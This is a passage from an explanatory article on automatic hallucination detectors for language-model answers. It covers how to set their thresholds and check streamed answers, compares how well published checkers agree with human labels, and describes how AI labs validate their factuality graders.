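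Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, report both kinds of figure. Despite its name, HalluGuard has nothing to do with HaluGate. It draws ten answers, builds a matrix K from the model's internal representations of them, and computes

score = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

The determinant det(K) is meant to capture errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. The other two terms are meant to capture unstable reasoning: σ_max is the most that a small change can grow in one generation step, and κ is the ratio of K's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. The main text implies that a larger determinant means a smaller error bound, but the appendix implies the opposite, so the results are better evidence for the score than its derivation is.

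These are results for answers by OPT-6.7B, an old open model, on RAGTruth. Inside, like the trained classifier SAPLMA, reads the model's hidden states.

| Method | AUROC | Errors caught at 10% false alarms | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard | 0.801 | 73.5% | 59.1% |
| Inside | 0.795 | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| SAPLMA | 0.789 | 68.0% | 58.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 64.8% | 52.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.666 | 55.7% | 45.7% |

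HalluGuard has the highest AUROC, but Inside catches slightly more errors at 5%. Even the best method misses four errors in ten there.

The true rates may well be lower. The AUROCs in the table rely on labels made by counting shared words, and HalluGuard's falls to 0.710 with labels from an LLM judge. The table's columns are also hard to reconcile. A method that catches 65% of errors at 10% false alarms and guesses at random on the rest would have an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but semantic entropy's is 0.70. The two sets of figures may come from different runs or labels. HalluGuard also needs ten answers per question, which takes a lot of computation on live traffic.

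### Setting a threshold on local data

Error rates vary widely, which is one reason not to reuse a published threshold: Blue Guardrails found hallucinations in 24% to 65% of answers in a pharmaceutical test. An operator can set its own threshold as follows:

1. Run the checker on live traffic without acting on its scores. HaluGate's "none" setting allows this.
2. Have people label a random sample of the answers as supported or unsupported.
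3. Sort the supported answers by risk score, and choose the threshold that only 5% of them exceed. With 400 supported answers, that means 20 of them lie above it.
4. Count how many of the unsupported answers lie above it too. That share is the recall.
5. Repeat the measurement on fresh labelled answers, because a threshold tends to look best on the data used to choose it.

The fourth step needs the most labels. If 5% of answers are unsupported, a sample of about 420 contains 21 of them. If the check caught 12 of those, that would suggest a recall of 57%, but the true recall could plausibly be from about 35% to 75%. Finding 100 unsupported answers would require labelling about 2,000 answers.

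Zeng and colleagues also mention flagging a fixed share of answers. A company whose reviewers can read 200 of 10,000 answers a day could flag the riskiest 2%. This needs no labels, but the company wouldn't know how many errors get through.

If the checker's score is a reliable probability of error, costs can set the threshold directly:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

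When a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any answer with at least a 10% chance of being wrong. Few scores are reliable enough for this without adjustment. In HaluGate, the operator also has to tune three thresholds together, since a stricter gate changes which answers reach the detector.

### Checking an answer while it streams

Most chat products stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. HaluGate's detector reads the finished answer, so the router has to hold the text back until the model is done. vLLM estimates that generation typically takes 5 to 30 seconds. A user who would normally see the first words after half a second might instead wait ten seconds for the whole answer. The check itself adds only a tenth of a second.

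The alternative is to show the text first and check it afterwards, but then the user may already have read the error. HTTP headers normally go out before the text, so they can't include the result of a check on the full answer, and neither can a warning at the top. Amazon's relevance score also can't mark a long answer irrelevant until the last chunk is checked, because the service counts the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is. AWS warns that users of the streaming version may see a whole irrelevant answer before the service marks it.

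An operator could also check and release an answer one sentence at a time. This shortens the wait, but the checker can't use later sentences to interpret earlier ones, and it can't take back a sentence the user has seen.

Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (July 2026) moves the check into generation, where a detector can influence the choice of the next token. A simple version that checks only numbers cut wrong numbers by more than 60% in every model tested, with little delay. In the Eiffel Tower example, it could stop "1950" before it reached the user. But a rule that only checks whether a number occurs in the source would miss the bank's 23.99%, which the source gives for a different charge. The version with a trained detector achieved a significant reduction (26.6%) in only one model, which splits text into tokens the same way as Llama 3.1. An operator that changes models might therefore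 have to retrain the detector.

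## How closely the scores agree with people

Most of these checkers have a published figure for how well they match human judgement, and the table gives one for each of the main methods. A method counts as available before delivery if it doesn't need the correct answer, even if it is slow or expensive.

| Method | Evidence | Before delivery? | Labels from | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
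| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | Fresh samples | Yes | Annotators of GPT-3 biographies | Pearson correlation, passages | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples | Yes | GPT-4 with reference answers | AUROC | 0.79 |
| FActScore, ChatGPT as judge | Wikipedia page | Yes, if a page exists | Freelance fact-checkers | F1, unsupported claims | 0.66–0.88 |
| SAFE | Google results | Yes | The same freelancers | Raw agreement | 72% |
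| VeriScore | Google results | Yes | Two annotators | Verdicts that were right | 97% of passes, 65% of rejections |
| MiniCheck | Supplied document | Yes | Annotators of ten datasets | Balanced accuracy | 74.7% |
| FACTS judges, newer pair | Supplied document | Yes | Human raters | Macro-F1 | 0.65 each |
| Medical claim check, GPT-4o | Guidelines | Yes | Medical raters | Recall, false claims in new questions | 46–52% |
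| HaluGate, detector only | Tool result or document | Yes | – | F1, unsupported text | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini as labeller | Correct answer | No | Three people | Kappa | 0.72 |
| RAGAS factual correctness | Correct answer | No | Nobody: a program planted errors | Pearson correlation with damage | −0.87 |

"Agreement with people" means something different in nearly every row. For SelfCheckGPT, it means that passages tended to get higher risk scores when annotators found more or worse errors in them. For SAFE, it means giving a claim the same label as a freelancer who could use only Wikipedia. For MiniCheck, it means matching the annotator's verdict on whether a document supports a claim. In the semantic entropy experiments, people only checked the quality of GPT-4's labels.

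The last two rows look strong, but both methods had the correct answer to compare with.

### Why the values don't form a ranking

Semantic entropy's 0.79 and SelfCheckGPT's 0.78 aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 0.5 on the first scale and 0 on the second. The first figure also comes from one-sentence answers by open models, while the second comes from error-filled biographies written by GPT-3.

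Most of these statistics also change with the share of false answers, even when the checker stays the same. The checker from the opening example catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On three different sets of answers, it would score as follows:

| False answers in the set | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1, false answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
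| 10% | 89.0% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

F1 nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while raw agreement falls. Very different checkers could therefore have the same F1 of 0.59. This one reaches it with 80% recall when one answer in ten is false, while HaluGate's detector reaches it with about 53% recall.

AUROC stays the same when only the share of wrong answers changes, but it drops when the errors are harder to spot. Semantic entropy, for example, did far better on errors that varied between samples than on errors the model kept repeating.

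The same difficulty affects older measures of text quality. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers first validated such measures. They generally reported good correlations with human judgement, but they used different tasks, datasets and statistics, so the results are not directly comparable. Later studies of a single measure can also conflict. One found that ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, was the weakest version of ROUGE on a set of news summaries, while another found it the best on different data.

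### Ninety per cent agreement without checking anything

Suppose people label 1,000 claims and call 900 of them true. A checker that passes every claim matches 900 labels, so it agrees with people 90% of the time. The checker says "true" every time and people say it 90% of the time, so chance agreement is

pₑ = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0

On the same claims, the checker from the opening example would catch 80 of the 100 false ones and wrongly flag 90 true ones. It would match 890 of the 1,000 labels, or 89%. That is slightly lower raw agreement than a program that flags nothing would get, but the checker's kappa is 0.53.

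The FACTS judges were tested on responses that people had labeled. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 76% of the human labels and GPT-5 matched 72%, while passing every response would have matched 79%. Gemini is clearly ahead on raw agreement, but both judges have a kappa of only about 0.3.

A program that passed every text without checking it would agree with people far more often on some datasets than on others. *TRUE* (2022) compared 12 metrics with human labels for groundedness on 11 datasets. In one set of summaries, 81.6% were labeled consistent with their source, and in another only 10.2% were. The program would agree with people at those same rates.

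When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be low even among careful raters, as it was for the four physicians who rated corrected cancer answers. It is more useful to publish the share of false claims that the checker caught and the share of true claims that it flagged. An operator can combine these rates with its own estimate of how many of its claims are false, provided those claims are about as hard to check as the ones tested.

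### Ranking systems, ranking answers and judging one answer

A developer choosing between two models needs a score that is higher on average for the more accurate model. Picking the best of several drafts requires a score that ranks the drafts correctly. A check before delivery compares a single answer's score with a threshold fixed in advance, and a score that works for choosing between models can fail completely at this.

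Suppose three models give true answers 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and a program scores each answer with the overall accuracy of the model that wrote it. The average scores rank the three models perfectly, with a correlation of 1. But all answers from the same model get the same score, so the AUROC within each model is 0.5, and the scores can't show which of a model's answers are false.

A checker can score every true answer above every false one and still let false answers through if its threshold is too low. If true answers get support scores between 0.96 and 0.99 and false ones get scores between 0.90 and 0.95, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.85 passes everything. An operator with labelled answers could fix this by raising the threshold. But no single threshold separates true from false if the scale shifts with the subject, for example if true answers about law score 0.7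 and false biographies score 0.8.

The rebuilt version of FActScore ranked models in almost the same order as the original but gave them much lower scores. Semantic entropy can rank questions, but it can't rank two drafts that answer the same question.

Earlier research on groundedness metrics had mostly reported how well they ranked systems, which reveals little about how well they judge single texts. Partly in response, *TRUE* measured how well each metric separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones. The three best metrics had average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.82, and averaging their scores raised this to 0.86. These results are better evidence than system rankings for using the metrics to check answers before delivery, but an operator still has to find a threshold.

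The scores may also agree less with people as models improve. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but had trouble telling medium-quality output from good output. If newer checkers share this weakness, a correlation measured on an older, error-prone model will overstate how well they agree with people on a current one.

### What experts notice

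All these figures are based on the assumption that the human labels are correct, but the labels depend on who gives them. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Each expert read two long answers to a question from Reddit, chose the better one and explained the choice in a paragraph. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question, and 260 judgements cost $845.

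The team compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers in an earlier OpenAI study. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 of theirs, and the crowd workers in 20. Twelve experts and six crowd workers chose an answer for its completeness, while crowd workers chose answers for being concise or specific more often than experts did. One expert noticed that an answer wrongly described blood thinners as breaking up clots. The crowd workers mostly checked statements against supplied documents, which covered only part of each answer.

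Yixiao Song, one of the study's two lead researchers, summarised the findings in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, writing that crowd workers and automatic metrics often miss factual errors that experts reliably find. The written explanations are only indirect evidence for this, because they don't show what people overlooked. The experts and crowd workers also judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given quality.

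*Style Over Substance* (2023) tested this more directly by having crowd workers and experts compare answers of known quality. The study converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. When crowd workers judged accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. Under the usual Elo formula, that eight-point gap means the correct answer would win only about 51% of comparisons. The experts were good at finding factual errors, but not perfect.

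The metrics that Xu and colleagues tested did little better than simple rules. On 129 pairs of answers that experts had judged, always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' preference 68% of the time. The best metric, a GPT-3 model trained on human preferences, matched it 69% of the time. Experts agreed with one another 80% of the time.

For factuality alone, the best metric was QAFactEval, which compares an answer with retrieved documents. It picked the same answer as people in 69% of 149 pairs, while ROUGE did so in 46%, which is worse than guessing. Non-experts labelled the pairs for factuality, so some of the mismatches may be the labellers' mistakes. These metrics are also old, but *LFQA-E* (2024) later tested 17 metrics on long answers and still found them unreliable.

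Experts also disagree about which of two answers is better. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, which Xu and colleagues attribute to experts weighing qualities such as completeness and clarity differently. Preferences are therefore poor labels for testing a factuality checker, since the preferred answer may contain more errors.

*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) collected more suitable labels, which a developer can compare directly with the claims that a checker flags. Three experts in each of seven fields marked the faulty phrases and sentences in answers to a total of 698 questions and explained what was wrong.

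### Faulty labels and the highest possible score

*TRUE* rechecked the labels of texts that its three best metrics had misclassified. The label was wrong for 35 of 80 texts that all three metrics had misclassified and 27 of 100 that only one or two had, compared with 10 of 100 texts chosen at random. Many of the metrics' apparent mistakes were therefore the annotators' mistakes, although the paper's own team made the new judgements.

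Besides the problems with labels, the metrics missed a subtle error in 21 of the 180 misclassified texts. These texts were often otherwise consistent with their sources.

Faulty labels limit how well any checker can score. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect checker will agree with only 90% of them. The other statistics can fall much further when false claims are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are really false, and that annotators mislabel one in ten claims of each kind. They will label 90 of the false claims as false, but also 90 of the true ones. A perfect checker, which flags exactly the 100 false claims, would get these results:

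| Statistic | Perfect checker's score |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% |
| Recall | 50% (90 of 180) |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% |
| Kappa | 0.59 |

If half the claims were true and half were false, the same labelling errors would give the perfect checker a balanced accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.80.

This example shows that labelling mistakes can partly explain a low score, and that small differences between good checkers may mean nothing. It doesn't show that the several checkers in the earlier sections with a balanced accuracy in the mid-70s are nearly perfect, because real labelling mistakes are concentrated in hard cases and the share of false claims varies between datasets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem with HealthBench, a test of health answers. OpenAI believes the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on it and recommends a newer version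 for measuring further progress.

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can also score higher than a checker that makes none. If the checker and the annotators both miss a changed number in a sentence that otherwise copies the document, that counts as agreement.

When researchers correct the labels by re-examining only the claims on which the checker and the annotators disagree, every correction raises the checker's score, and claims that both got wrong stay hidden. A fair review also includes a random sample of the claims on which the checker and annotators agreed. SAFE's wins over the annotators came from a review of only the disagreements.

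### How laboratories validate their own graders

AI companies use similar graders to report how often their own models make false statements. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a language model with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. To validate this grader, people independently assessed the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors than the people did.

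The 75% is raw agreement, so its meaning depends on how many claims people and the grader each called false. If both called half of the claims false, kappa would be 0.50. If people called 10% false and the grader called 25% false, it would be 0.17. People judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so the figure doesn't cover errors that the extraction step missed. As with SAFE, the favourable conclusion about the grader is based on a review of disagreements.

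A grader of this quality may still be good enough to compare models. OpenAI reports that the share of false claims was 65% smaller for GPT-5's reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3. The same grader scored both models, so many of its mistakes should cancel out unless one model's style makes it miss more false claims.

In a second test, o3 graded answers to the LongFact and FActScore questions. It found more than five times as many errors in its own answers as in GPT-5's. Model judges tend to favour their own writing, so using o3 as the grader probably didn't help GPT-5.

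Absolute rates require a more accurate grader. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing in five fields, including law and finance. If that is a share of claims, the grader passed more than 99% of them. If it agreed with people on only 75% of claims, as in the August validation, people would reject about a quarter of them. Otherwise, agreement on these answers was much higher than in August. The 75% figure is therefore little help in judging whether the 1% is right.

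Google DeepMind's validation of the FACTS judges, also from December 2025, is more informative because it reports both how often the judges passed ungrounded responses and how often they rejected grounded ones. The judges agreed with people about as often as OpenAI's grader did, but they missed many ungrounded responses. OpenAI's grader may do better or worse, since it checks claims against the web, while the FACTS judges check whole responses against a document.

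In 2026, OpenAI changed how it used human judgement and began testing models on past conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. It appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026). The September card gives no new rate of agreement between the grader and people.

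The second measure is easier to grade because the grader knows which statement to check. But users can be wrong about the errors they report, and they report only those they notice. If they resemble the crowd workers in *Style Over Substance*, they will miss many mistakes that are fluently written. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors, so the results don't show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.
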